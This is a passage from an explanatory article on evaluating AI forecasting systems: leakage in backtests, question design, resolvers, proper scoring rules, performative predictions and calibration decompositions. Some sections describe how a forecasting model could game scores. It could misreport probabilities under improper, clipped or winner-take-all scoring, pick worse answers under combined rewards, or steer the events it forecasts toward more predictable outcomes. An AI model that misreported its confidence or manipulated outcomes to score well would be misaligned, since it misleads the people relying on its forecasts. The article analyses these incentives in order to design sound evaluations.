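Only the improvements with Tavily and Exa were statistically significant. The 10% for the saved results came mostly from false alarms by the language model that judged the pages and from outcomes that were already public (for example, a film's review score might already have passed the question's threshold). The market's own forecasts scored 0.176 over the whole set, so a backtest with Exa's filter would have made an ordinary model look far better than the market.

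Even if every page is old, search results may reflect later events because a modern search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although most of the world had no special interest in it until the pandemic. Later events probably caused this ranking, though the researchers can't prove it.

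Deleting leaking pages after the search only partly fixes the problem. An earlier version of a deleted page may have pointed to the wrong outcome, so deletion can remove evidence that would have misled a real forecaster. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) uses a tool that retrieves Wikipedia articles as they stood on the forecast date. This restores the original text and avoids a search engine's ranking, but the set of sources is much narrower.

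### Questions written with hindsight

Choosing questions because they have resolved can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a backtest in 2025 that includes a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which had by then resolved to "no". She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 and uses only resolved questions can rule out "yes". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues, were no longer real forecasting problems for this sort of reason.

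Questions that a language model writes from later news articles can give away their answers, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One such dataset, by Dai and colleagues, includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on these questions without giving it any evidence about the events. On questions with four options, it was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from forecasting platforms, it was right only 55% of the time for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold, compared with 50% for guessing.

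Question writers who work from later news articles can also miss questions that a forecaster could reasonably have faced earlier. For example, a company that closes early in the year soon drops out of the news, so they are unlikely to ask about its third-quarter revenue, even though that was a reasonable question before the closure.

### Temporal masking

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) try to block several of these routes by limiting the information each part of the system receives. They first freeze a collection of news articles at the forecast date, leaving out any with a missing or ambiguous date. They then use only these articles to generate a question about an event that should resolve later. The *predictor*, the model they are training or testing, receives only articles from on or before the forecast date and gives a probability. A separate *resolver*,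 Gemini 2.5 Flash, uses later articles to determine what happened, without access to the forecast.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* uses the same procedure. One example question is whether the Trump administration would officially announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on imports from India before 1 March 2026. The forecast date is 15 January, so the predictor can read articles up to that day, and the resolver settles the question from later articles.

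Masking prevents the question writer from building the outcome into the question, as long as the writer has no later knowledge. If the writer is a language model whose training data extend past the forecast date, it could still favour events covered in those data. The procedure also relies on publishers' dates, and an edited article can keep its original date. Turtel and colleagues therefore also require every training event to resolve after the predictor's stated training cutoff, but this safeguard depends on the stated cutoff being accurate.

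After training on the outcomes, Qwen3-32B's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Leaks in the articles would probably have helped the untrained version too, so they are less likely to explain the improvement than to explain either score alone.

Training on outcomes can also cause leakage, because the answer to one question can reveal the answer to another. For example, a model trained on the result of a general election can infer who won the winning party's primary. Turtel and colleagues trained on forecasts dated up to 30 January 2025 and tested on forecasts dated from 1 February. But their questions ran for between a few days and several weeks, so a training question from late January could have resolved in mid-February, after the first test forecasts. A stricter split would drop every training question that resolved after the test period began.

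### Scoring only what has resolved so far

Live tests avoid most leakage, but scoring them too early can still distort the results. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions of the form "Will it happen this year?", each with a true probability of 30%, and the events that do happen are spread evenly through the year. By the end of June, about 15 events have happened and their questions have resolved to "yes". The other 85 questions are still open, because a "no" isn't certain until 31 December.

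If the evaluator scores what has resolved so far, a correct forecast of 30% gets (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on every question, which is worse than always saying 50%. By the end of the year there are about 30 "yes" and 70 "no" outcomes, and the average is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A reckless forecaster who says 90% every time has the opposite experience:

| Date of scoring | Always 30% (correct) | Always 90% |
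|---|---|---|
| End of June: 15 resolved, all "yes" | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| End of December: 30 "yes", 70 "no" | 0.21 | 0.57 |

More questions wouldn't help, since a thousand of them would give the same misleading averages in June. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, as when the question is whether a government will survive the year, because only a "no" can be known before the year ends.

The remedy is to score by fixed closing dates. All questions with the same closing date enter the average once that date has passed, even if some outcomes were clear months earlier. An evaluator who wants results by the summer should ask "Will it happen by 30 June?" from the start. In this example, the correct forecast would then be 15%, and its average score would be about 0.13. The same rule helps in backtests, where Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the evaluator could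 by now have verified every possible answer.

### Deciding what happened

A question needs a rule that settles it in cases its author didn't expect. In the tariff example, two careful resolvers could disagree about whether a cut from 50% to 25% counts as a suspension, and the forecaster also has to guess how the resolver will read the rule. A good question states the deadline, the source that settles it, and what happens if that source is late or revises its figures.

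*ForecastGym* has a language model screen out questions with vague rules and excludes disputed outcomes. Turtel and colleagues discard cases that their resolver can't settle with high confidence. Both policies reduce errors, but they also change which questions are scored. It is often easier to confirm that something happened than that it didn't, so discarding uncertain cases may remove more "no" outcomes than "yes" outcomes. Evaluators should at least report how many questions they dropped and why.

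Automated resolvers make mistakes. Paleka and colleagues cite earlier work, by some of the same researchers, in which a resolver that used the search service Perplexity had an error rate of 1% to 5%. They also note that Polymarket has settled questions wrongly or controversially several times, so official outcomes can also be wrong.

Even a few errors in recording outcomes matter for rare events. If a forecaster gives an event its true probability of 2%, the average Brier score is 0.0196 when outcomes are recorded correctly. If the resolver reverses 3% of outcomes at random, the average rises to about 0.047, and most of that comes from the resolver's mistakes. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so these errors penalise justified confidence. Having people check a random sample of outcomes gives an estimate of the error rate. It also helps to use different models as forecaster and resolver,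 because the same model could misread an article the same way in both roles.

### Topics, horizons and shared causes

Many of the questions in these tests come from prediction markets, so they reflect the interests of the markets' users. Polymarket has many questions about sports and cryptocurrency, while Manifold has personal ones, such as whether the person who wrote the question will go to the gym. Tests that draw on databases can be just as lopsided. In a set of 6,402 questions from the live benchmark ForecastBench, Paleka and colleagues counted 3,220 from a single database of armed conflict, all written from two templates.

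The mix of question types can decide the result. Standard sports bets made up more than half of *ForecastGym*'s test cases, and on these the models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score. Almost all of their shortfall came from other questions, such as album sales, review scores and awards, so the gap would have been much wider without the sports bets. The range of horizons matters too. *ForecastGym* covers events up to 14 days away and the tariff question's dataset covers 7 to 90 days, so neither provides much evidence about forecasts for several years ahead.

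Questions can also depend on a common cause. Imagine 20 questions about next year's policies, each with an 80% chance of "yes" if candidate A wins an election and 20% if B wins, where the candidates have equal chances. The honest forecast is 50% on each question, which scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who assumes A will win says 80% on every question. The gambler's expected score is 0.16 if A wins and 0.52 if B wins, which averages to a worse score of 0.34, but if A wins, the gambler will probably beat the honest forecaster. If many models enter, the top score may come from a lucky assumption about the election. Paleka and colleagues, who describe this problem, say it is unclear whether current models behave this way.

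*ForecastGym* limits the problem by keeping at most one question per real-world event. If that leaves too few questions, an evaluator can group related ones and resample whole groups when estimating uncertainty, as Zhang and Stadie do with questions from the same source and month. Neither method removes the effect of a shock, such as a pandemic, that influences nearly every outcome in the period. Paleka and colleagues recommend addressing such shocks with several separate test periods, each with its own forecast date.

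### A checklist for published tests

These questions help to judge whether a published test was really about the future:

- Did the researchers record the forecasts before the outcomes existed? If so, most of the questions about leakage below are already answered.
- In a backtest, did the developer release the model before the events resolved? A stated training cutoff is weaker evidence, and an instruction to ignore later knowledge is hardly evidence at all.
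- Did someone save the search results while the questions were open, or did the model search later with a date filter?
- Who or what wrote the questions, and could the writer have known the outcomes?
- Could the researchers have verified a "no" as well as a "yes" by the day they computed the scores?
- If they trained the model on resolved questions, did all of those resolve before the first test forecast?
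- Did the score include every question that closed in the test period, and how many did the researchers discard?
- Who settled the outcomes, and how often did a human check find a mistake?
- How many separate events do the questions cover, and do the results hold across topics, horizons and test periods?
- Could the model see a market price or a human forecast for the same question? This isn't leakage of the outcome, but the model may only have copied someone else's forecast.

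## Choosing a scoring rule

Under some obvious scoring methods, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting a number they don't believe. Proper scoring rules avoid this. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) set out the theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which most later work cites, usually in the 2007 journal version. They treat higher scores as better, so the formulas below reverse the signs to make lower scores better.

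### Honest reports and expected scores

Let q be the probability that a forecaster actually gives an event, and p the probability it reports. A scoring rule assigns S(p, 1) if the event happens and S(p, 0) if it doesn't, so the forecaster's expected score is

$$\bar S(p;q)=q\,S(p,1)+(1-q)\,S(p,0)$$

The rule is *proper* if, for every q, reporting p = q minimizes the expected score. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected score.

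For the Brier score, S(p, 1) = (1 − p)² and S(p, 0) = p². Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The reported probability doesn't affect the second term. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper, and misreporting worsens the expected score by (p − q)².

The expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the only minimum is at p = q. Subtracting the expected score of the honest report leaves the cost of misreporting:

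$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is the KL divergence between the two forecasts, with q as the reference.

Suppose the actual probability is 0.8 and the forecaster considers three reports:

| Report | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.6400 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 | 0.640 |
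| 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.1825 | 0.555 |

If an event has a probability of 0.8, a forecaster who reports 0.95 scores better than one who reports 0.8 whenever the event happens. The 0.95 report still scores worse on average, because it loses much more when the event doesn't happen than it gains when it does. Under the Brier score, reports of 0.95 and 0.65 are equally bad on average because each is 0.15 away from 0.8. Under the log score, reporting 0.95 instead of 0.8 adds 0.140 to the expected penalty, while reporting 0.65 adds only 0.054. Even a forecaster who reports 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.160, because the outcome is uncertain.

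A graph also shows this. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score, q(1 − q), forms an arch when plotted against q, highest at 0.5 and zero at both ends. The expected score of any fixed report is a straight line that touches the arch where q equals the report and lies above it everywhere else. Gneiting and Raftery prove that every proper rule works this way, apart from some technical exceptions. The tangents of any curve G that bends downwards give a proper rule, with S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p). Setting G(p) = p(1 − p) gives the Brier scores, (1 − p)² and p².

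### How proper rules differ

Strictly proper scoring rules all have the same best report, but they can rank two imperfect reports differently. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.97, one model reports 0.9, and another reports 0.999. Under the Brier score, the second model does better, with an expected loss 0.0008 above the minimum, compared with 0.0049 for the first. Under the log score, the first model does better, with an excess loss of 0.037, compared with 0.073 for the second.

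Thinking about decisions helps to explain the difference. Suppose that treating a healthy patient costs c and failing to treat a sick one costs 1 − c. Treatment is then the cheaper choice whenever the probability of disease is above c. A doctor who relies on a report of p when the true probability is q will choose wrongly only if the threshold c lies between p and q, and the expected loss is then the distance between c and q. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish (1989), by which a proper rule adds up such losses over all thresholds, giving each threshold a weight w(c):

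$$\bar S(p;q)-\bar S(q;q)=\int_q^p (c-q)\,w(c)\,dc$$

If all the weights are positive, the integral is positive except when p = q, so any choice of positive weights gives a strictly proper rule.

| Rule | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Weight on threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − p)² | p² | 2 |
| Log | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) | 1/(c(1 − c)) |
| Spherical | 1 − p/r, where r = √(p² + (1 − p)²) | 1 − (1 − p)/r | 1/(c² + (1 − c)²)^1.5 |
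| Beta(a, b) | (1 − c)w(c) added up from p to 1 | c·w(c) added up from 0 to p | proportional to c^(a−1) × (1 − c)^(b−1), with a total of 1 |

The log score's weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 101 at 0.01, and grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of zero and it happens, the log score is infinite, and the average stays infinite however many good forecasts are included. The Brier and spherical scores can't exceed 1. The spherical score's weight falls from 2.8 at a threshold of 0.5 to 1 at 0 and 1, so it penalizes errors near 0 and 1 relatively lightly.

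The beta family, which Buja and colleagues introduced in 2005, lets the evaluator choose how much errors count in each part of the probability range. Beta(1, 1) weights all probabilities equally and gives half the Brier score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* also uses Beta(2, 8), which has 80% of its weight below 0.3, and Beta(8, 8), which has 90% of its weight between 0.3 and 0.7. All three are strictly proper, but the incentive to report accurately can be very weak where the weights are small. If the true probability is 0.8, reporting 0.95 instead raises the expected loss by 0.011 under Beta(1, 1), 0.0001 under Beta(8, 8), and less than a millionth under Beta(2, 8).

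### Clipping the log score

Evaluators often *clip* forecasts, moving extreme probabilities to a fixed limit, to avoid infinite scores. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* clips forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst possible log score is about 6.9. The clipped rule is still proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of one in two thousand and one in a million get the same score.

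Ye and colleagues point out that a log score with a floor under the probability isn't exactly proper. Suppose the evaluator takes the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, raises it to 0.001 if it is lower, and takes minus the logarithm. For an event with a true probability of 0.2%, the honest report has an expected score of 0.0144. A report of zero scores 6.91 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 0.002 × 6.91 = 0.0138, which is lower and therefore better. With this floor, a forecaster does best by rounding every probability below about 0.27% down to zero. For yes-or-no questions, clipping the forecast at both ends before scoring avoids the problem, because a report of zero then also receives a small penalty when the event doesn't happen.

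The choice of limit can also change a ranking. If a system gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs on one of 100 questions, that forecast adds 0.069 to its average log score with a limit of 0.001, and 0.138 with a limit of one in a million. Reports of log scores should always include the limit.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

The Brier score is a sensible default for comparing forecasters on everyday questions because it is easy to interpret and limits the effect of wrongly recorded outcomes. If a resolver mistakenly records "yes" for an event that a model gave a probability of 0.001, the model's penalty on that question is 0.998 under the Brier score but 6.9 under the log score.

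The log score is better for rare but serious events, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand matters a great deal. Confusing those two probabilities worsens the Brier score by less than 0.0001 on average. The log score is also the natural choice for comparing hypotheses, because the difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them. Gneiting and Raftery trace this observation to I. J. Good in 1952.

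If the evaluator knows which decisions depend on the forecasts, a beta score can put more weight on the probability thresholds that matter for those decisions. For a clinic that decides on treatment at thresholds between 10% and 30%, Beta(2, 8) would be more relevant than Brier. If it isn't clear how people will use the forecasts, it seems best to report both the Brier and log scores. When these rank two models differently, the extreme forecasts are the first thing to check. The evaluator should choose the main score before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to pick one under which a favoured model wins.

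### Several outcomes

For a question with several possible outcomes, the Brier score sums the squared errors over all of them, and the log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With two outcomes, this version of the Brier score is twice the usual one.

The number of options affects the Brier score. A forecaster who gives K options equal probabilities scores 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two options and 0.9 for ten. In Ye and colleagues' tests, uniform guessing scored 0.771 on the Forecast-Dojo benchmark and 0.680 on FutureX. Average scores from different question sets are therefore not comparable without a baseline such as the uniform-guessing score.

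Neither score depends on the order of the options. Suppose a central bank raises its rate. One model had assigned probabilities of 0.1 to a cut, 0.6 to a hold and 0.3 to a rise, while another had assigned 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Both have a Brier score of 0.86 and a log score of 1.20, although the first model's forecast was closer to the outcome. The *ranked probability score* accounts for order by scoring cumulative probabilities. The first model assigned 0.1 to "a cut" and 0.7 to "a cut or a hold", and neither happened, so its score is 0.1² + 0.7² = 0.50. The second model's score is 0.6² + 0.7² = 0.85.

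### Quantities

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) does the same for numbers. Matheson and Winkler proposed it in 1976, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) confirms that it is strictly proper (for distributions with a finite mean). Let F(y) be the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most y, and x the value that occurs. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,x)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(y)-\mathbf 1\{y\ge x\}\bigr)^2\,dy$$

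where the second term is 1 for values of y from x upwards and 0 below x. For each threshold y, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the quantity be at most y?"

Suppose a model considers inflation rates of 2.6%, 2.9% and 3.2% equally likely, and inflation turns out to be 3.5%. F is 1/3 between 2.6 and 2.9, 2/3 between 2.9 and 3.2, and 1 above 3.2, while the correct value is 0 below 3.5. Each of the three intervals between 2.6 and 3.5 is 0.3 wide, so the CRPS is 0.3 × (1/9 + 4/9 + 1) = 0.467 percentage points. A model that answered only 2.9% would score 0.6, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error. If inflation had been 2.9%, the single number would have scored 0 and the spread-out forecast 0.067.

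When the forecast is a set of samples, a convenient equivalent formula for the CRPS is the average distance from the samples to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two samples drawn independently. In the example, that is 0.6 − 0.133 = 0.467. The CRPS has the same unit as the quantity being forecast, so averaging it across questions in dollars and questions in percentages means little unless the evaluator rescales the scores first.

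The log score also works for quantities if it uses the probability density at the observed value instead of a probability. It gives no credit for density placed near the observed value, and forecasters can exploit it when the data take only certain values. If all the outcomes are whole numbers, a forecaster can put tall, narrow spikes of density on the whole numbers and get an extremely good score without knowing more about the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a forecasting competition in 2005.

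Some models provide only an interval. For an interval from l to u that should contain the value with probability 1 − α, Gneiting and Raftery recommend the *interval score*. This is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the value falls outside the interval. For a 95% interval, each unit of distance adds a penalty of 40. A 95% interval for inflation from 2.0% to 3.8% scores 1.8 if inflation is 3.5%, but 1.8 + 40 × 0.2 = 9.8 if it is 4.0%.

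Checking coverage and average width separately can favour the wrong intervals. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a series whose uncertainty varied over time, and compared three ways of constructing 95% intervals. All three covered the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79 and an interval score of 10.64. Intervals from the true distribution were wider on average, at 4.00, but had a better (lower) score of 9.55. The narrowest method had a low average width because its intervals shrank to almost nothing when uncertainty was highest.

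### Scores that reward misreporting

Accuracy is the share of outcomes for which the option the forecaster rated most likely was right. It is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores how confident the forecast was. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* criticises several recent benchmarks for relying on it. If an event has a probability of 0.6, a forecaster who reports 0.6 and one who reports 1 have the same expected accuracy, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40, where lower is better.

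Absolute error is worse than accuracy because it rewards exaggeration. If a system believes an event has probability 0.8, the expected absolute error of a report p is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p. Honestly reporting 0.8 gives an expected error of 0.32, while reporting 1 lowers it to 0.20.

Gneiting and Raftery show how improper scores can mislead on real data. They took 16,015 forecasts of sea-level air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model, and turned each set of runs into a normal distribution around its average. The distribution's standard deviation was that of the runs multiplied by some factor. Typical errors were about 1.55 times the typical spread of the runs, so the best factor should be well above 1. Four proper scores were best at factors between 1.62 and 2.41. Two improper scores, which simply rewarded high probability at or near the observed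 value, were best at 0.05 and 0.02, so an evaluator who used either would have chosen forecasts that claimed near-certainty.

A proper rule also stops rewarding honest reports if only the winner gets a prize. Suppose two forecasters know that an event has a probability of 0.8, and the one with the better Brier score takes the whole prize. If both report 0.8, they tie. If one reports 0.81, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 80% of the time. With many honest rivals, even reporting 0.79 is better than tying with them, since it gives a 20% chance of winning outright. Paying each forecaster according to its own score removes the incentive to misreport. A public leaderboard may create a similar incentive for AI developers if only first place attracts attention.

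Letting forecasters skip questions without penalty rewards them for avoiding hard ones, as with the refusals discussed earlier. Suppose half the questions concern events with a probability of 0.95 and half concern events with a probability of 0.6. An honest forecaster who answers everything has an expected Brier score of 0.144. Skipping the harder half lowers it to 0.048. If scores are totaled instead of averaged, answering nothing gives a perfect zero. Filling in 0.5 for each skipped question removes the advantage, because an honest answer then has an expected score at least as good as a skip. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* uses a stricter rule in training, penalizing an unusable answer at least as heavily as the worst valid forecast.

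### Forecasts that affect the outcome

A forecast can influence the event it predicts, though we have assumed so far that it doesn't. For example, a prominent forecast of a bank run could cause one. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named such forecasts *performative predictions*, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study them in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

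Suppose an event has a probability of 0.3 + 0.3p once a forecaster has reported p. Only one report is accurate after its own influence, namely 3/7, or about 0.429. But the expected Brier score of a report p is

$$(0.3+0.3p)(1-p)^2+(0.7-0.3p)p^2=0.3-0.3p+0.4p^2$$

which is lowest at p = 0.375. The event then has a probability of 0.4125, so the forecaster gets its best score with a report that is almost four percentage points too low. Lowering the report makes the event less likely, which moves its probability further from 0.5 and makes the outcome easier to predict. The gain is small (0.2438 against 0.2449 for the accurate report), but the incentive does point away from honesty.

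Oesterheld and colleagues prove that examples of this kind exist for every strictly proper rule. For yes-or-no questions, a rule can keep the error as small as one likes, but its stakes must then vary enormously across the probability scale. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this. They also point out that more than one forecast can be self-fulfilling. In their example of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once depositors had read them. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the score gives no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run unlikely.

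One remedy is to stop rewarding the forecaster for influencing the event. At each step, the forecaster reports the event's current probability as if it were fixed, and the probability then changes in response to the report. Starting from 0.375, the reports go to 0.4125, then 0.424, and settle at 0.429. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some common training methods lead to accurate forecasts in this way, and that prediction markets produce nearly accurate ones if each trader is small relative to the market.

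Another remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a Covid forecast. If policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents that outcome, no single forecast can be right, but a pair of forecasts can be, with one assuming distancing and the other assuming none.

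Conditional forecasts, however, create a new incentive for the forecaster to influence which option people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker wants a good outcome, which has a probability of 0.5 under option A and 0.25 under option B. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks A and the expected log score is 0.693, where lower is better. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 0.2 chance of success, the decision-maker picks B, so the false claim about A is never tested. The forecaster's expected log score improves to 0.562 because the outcome under B is more predictable.

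Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and score each one relative to the others. Steering the decision towards a more predictable option then helps every forecaster equally, so none gains from it. The mechanism worked in a toy environment, though the main proof assumes all forecasters know the true probabilities. Chen and colleagues proposed choosing options at random, giving every option some chance, but few people would agree to take a terrible option occasionally to give a forecaster a reason to report honestly. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard proper rules generally fail here even for conditional forecasts. They suggest either rewarding the forecaster partly for how well the decision turns out or scoring it with an unbiased estimate of the divergence between its forecast and the resulting distribution.

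None of this should matter in a backtest, where outcomes are already fixed, or in a live test where nobody acts on the forecasts. It could matter for a widely used forecasting system. Hudson suggests several ways a model could come to influence outcomes without anyone training it to. For instance, it might learn from historical data to aim for good scores, then keep that aim when its forecasts affect events.

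### Testing a model and training it

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting optimal for a forecaster that maximises its expected score. A language model that is only being tested may not have that aim, and the score often has no consequences for it. Using a proper rule therefore doesn't reveal the model's motives. A good average score is evidence that the model's probabilities were accurate, but a bad one could result from ignorance, poor elicitation or deliberate misreporting. Evaluators should still use proper rules for tests, because an improper rule can rank an exaggerated forecast above an accurate one whatever the model is trying to do.

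If a developer trains a model on its scores, the scoring rule's incentive affects what the model learns, but details of the training can change that incentive. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common method, a model answers the same question several times and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the model's answers cluster closely around it. The Brier scores then vary about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so the cases where the event happens get four times as much relative influence as they should. By Ye and colleagues' formula for large groups, training then pushes the model as if the true probability were 0.94 (odds of 16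 to 1 instead of 4 to 1). In practice, they found that the division made trained models' probabilities worse but hardly affected how often the outcome rated most likely was right. Both they and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* omit the division. Even without it, different proper rules produced models with somewhat different strengths.

Combining a proper score with another reward can also encourage a model to choose worse answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) considers models that choose an answer and state their confidence in it, and are rewarded for both correctness and a good confidence score. The model still does best by stating its true confidence, but under the log score a worse answer may have a higher expected reward. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, minus the log score of the stated confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected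 reward of −0.19, while an absurd answer with a 1% chance has −0.05, because the model can be almost sure that it is wrong. With the Brier score, the expected rewards are 0.25 and 0.0001, so the model does better by choosing the answer that is more likely to be right.

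## Breaking a score into calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can have the same average Brier score for different reasons. One may distinguish likely from unlikely events well but state probabilities that are too extreme, while the other states probabilities that match observed frequencies but hardly vary from question to question. The first can improve by making its probabilities less extreme, but the second needs better information. Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score measures these two faults separately.

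### Murphy's decomposition

Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts. It gives 50 events a probability of 0.2, and 15 of them happen. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.8, and 35 of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.22.

To apply Murphy's decomposition, group the forecasts by stated probability. Let w be the share of all forecasts that fall in group k, p the probability stated in that group, q the share of its events that happened, and ȳ the share that happened overall. Then

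$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

Half the events happened, so the uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two groups had event rates of 30% and 70%, each 0.2 away from the overall rate, so the discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. Each stated probability was 0.1 away from its group's event rate, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.22. (Murphy's names for the last two terms are "resolution" and "reliability", so in his terms a low reliability is good.)

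*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the proof. Within a group of forecasts that share a stated probability p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the group's observed event rate. This follows from the same algebra that shows the Brier score is proper. The first term is the calibration error. The second term, averaged over the groups, equals the overall uncertainty minus the variance of the groups' event rates. That variance is the discrimination, and it is also the variance the forecasts would have if each stated probability were replaced with the observed event rate.

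Here are five forecasters facing questions of which half resolve to "yes", each using its two probabilities equally often:

| Stated probabilities | Share that happened | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 30% and 70% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.33 and 0.67 | 33% and 67% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 0.47 and 0.53 | 0% and 100% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Always 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
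| 0.8 and 0.2 | 30% and 70% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

The forecaster who says 0.47 and 0.53 perfectly separates the events that happen from those that don't, so replacing the two numbers with 0 and 1 would give a perfect score. No such correction would help the forecaster who says 0.33 and 0.67, because those probabilities are already calibrated.

A system that assigns every event the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish more likely events from less likely ones. Its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, which makes that term a natural benchmark.

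*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that the discrimination term doesn't depend on whether higher probabilities go to the more likely or the less likely events. A forecaster who assigns 0 to every event that happens and 1 to every event that doesn't has the maximum possible discrimination and a calibration error of 1. The forecaster in the last row, who says 0.8 about the less likely events, has a milder form of the same problem.

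The uncertainty term depends on the questions and not on the forecaster, which matters when comparing scores from different question sets. Li and colleagues decomposed the scores of Claude Opus on Polymarket questions that resolved before 2025 and on questions that resolved from the end of June 2025:

| Term | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Discrimination | 0.048 | 0.034 |
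| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The model's Brier score was 0.014 better on the later questions, but the uncertainty term was 0.018 lower, so the change in questions more than accounts for the improvement. The model's advantage over a constant forecast of the base rate shrank slightly, from 0.026 to 0.022. Its probabilities were better calibrated on the later questions but distinguished less well between events that happened and events that didn't, though the 95% intervals for both terms overlap between periods.

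On a single set of questions, the uncertainty term is the same for every forecaster and cancels out of any comparison. *Foresight Arena* (2026) uses this to split an AI agent's advantage over a prediction market into a gain in discrimination and a gain in calibration. Its random forecaster had a very large calibration error and almost no discrimination. The language-model agents had low calibration errors and discrimination close to or better than the market's.

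Other proper scores decompose in the same way. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proves this for a family of scores built from Bregman divergences, including the log score. For the log score, KL divergences replace the squared differences. The 100 forecasts above have an uncertainty of 0.693, a discrimination of 0.082 and a calibration error of 0.028, which gives a log score of 0.639.

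### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Real forecasts take many values, so evaluators usually sort them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. A *reliability diagram* plots each bin's average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of its events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5, with Nel's ten bins merged in pairs:

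| Stated probability | Average forecast | Share that happened | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 68 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 73 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 70 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 53 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 36 |

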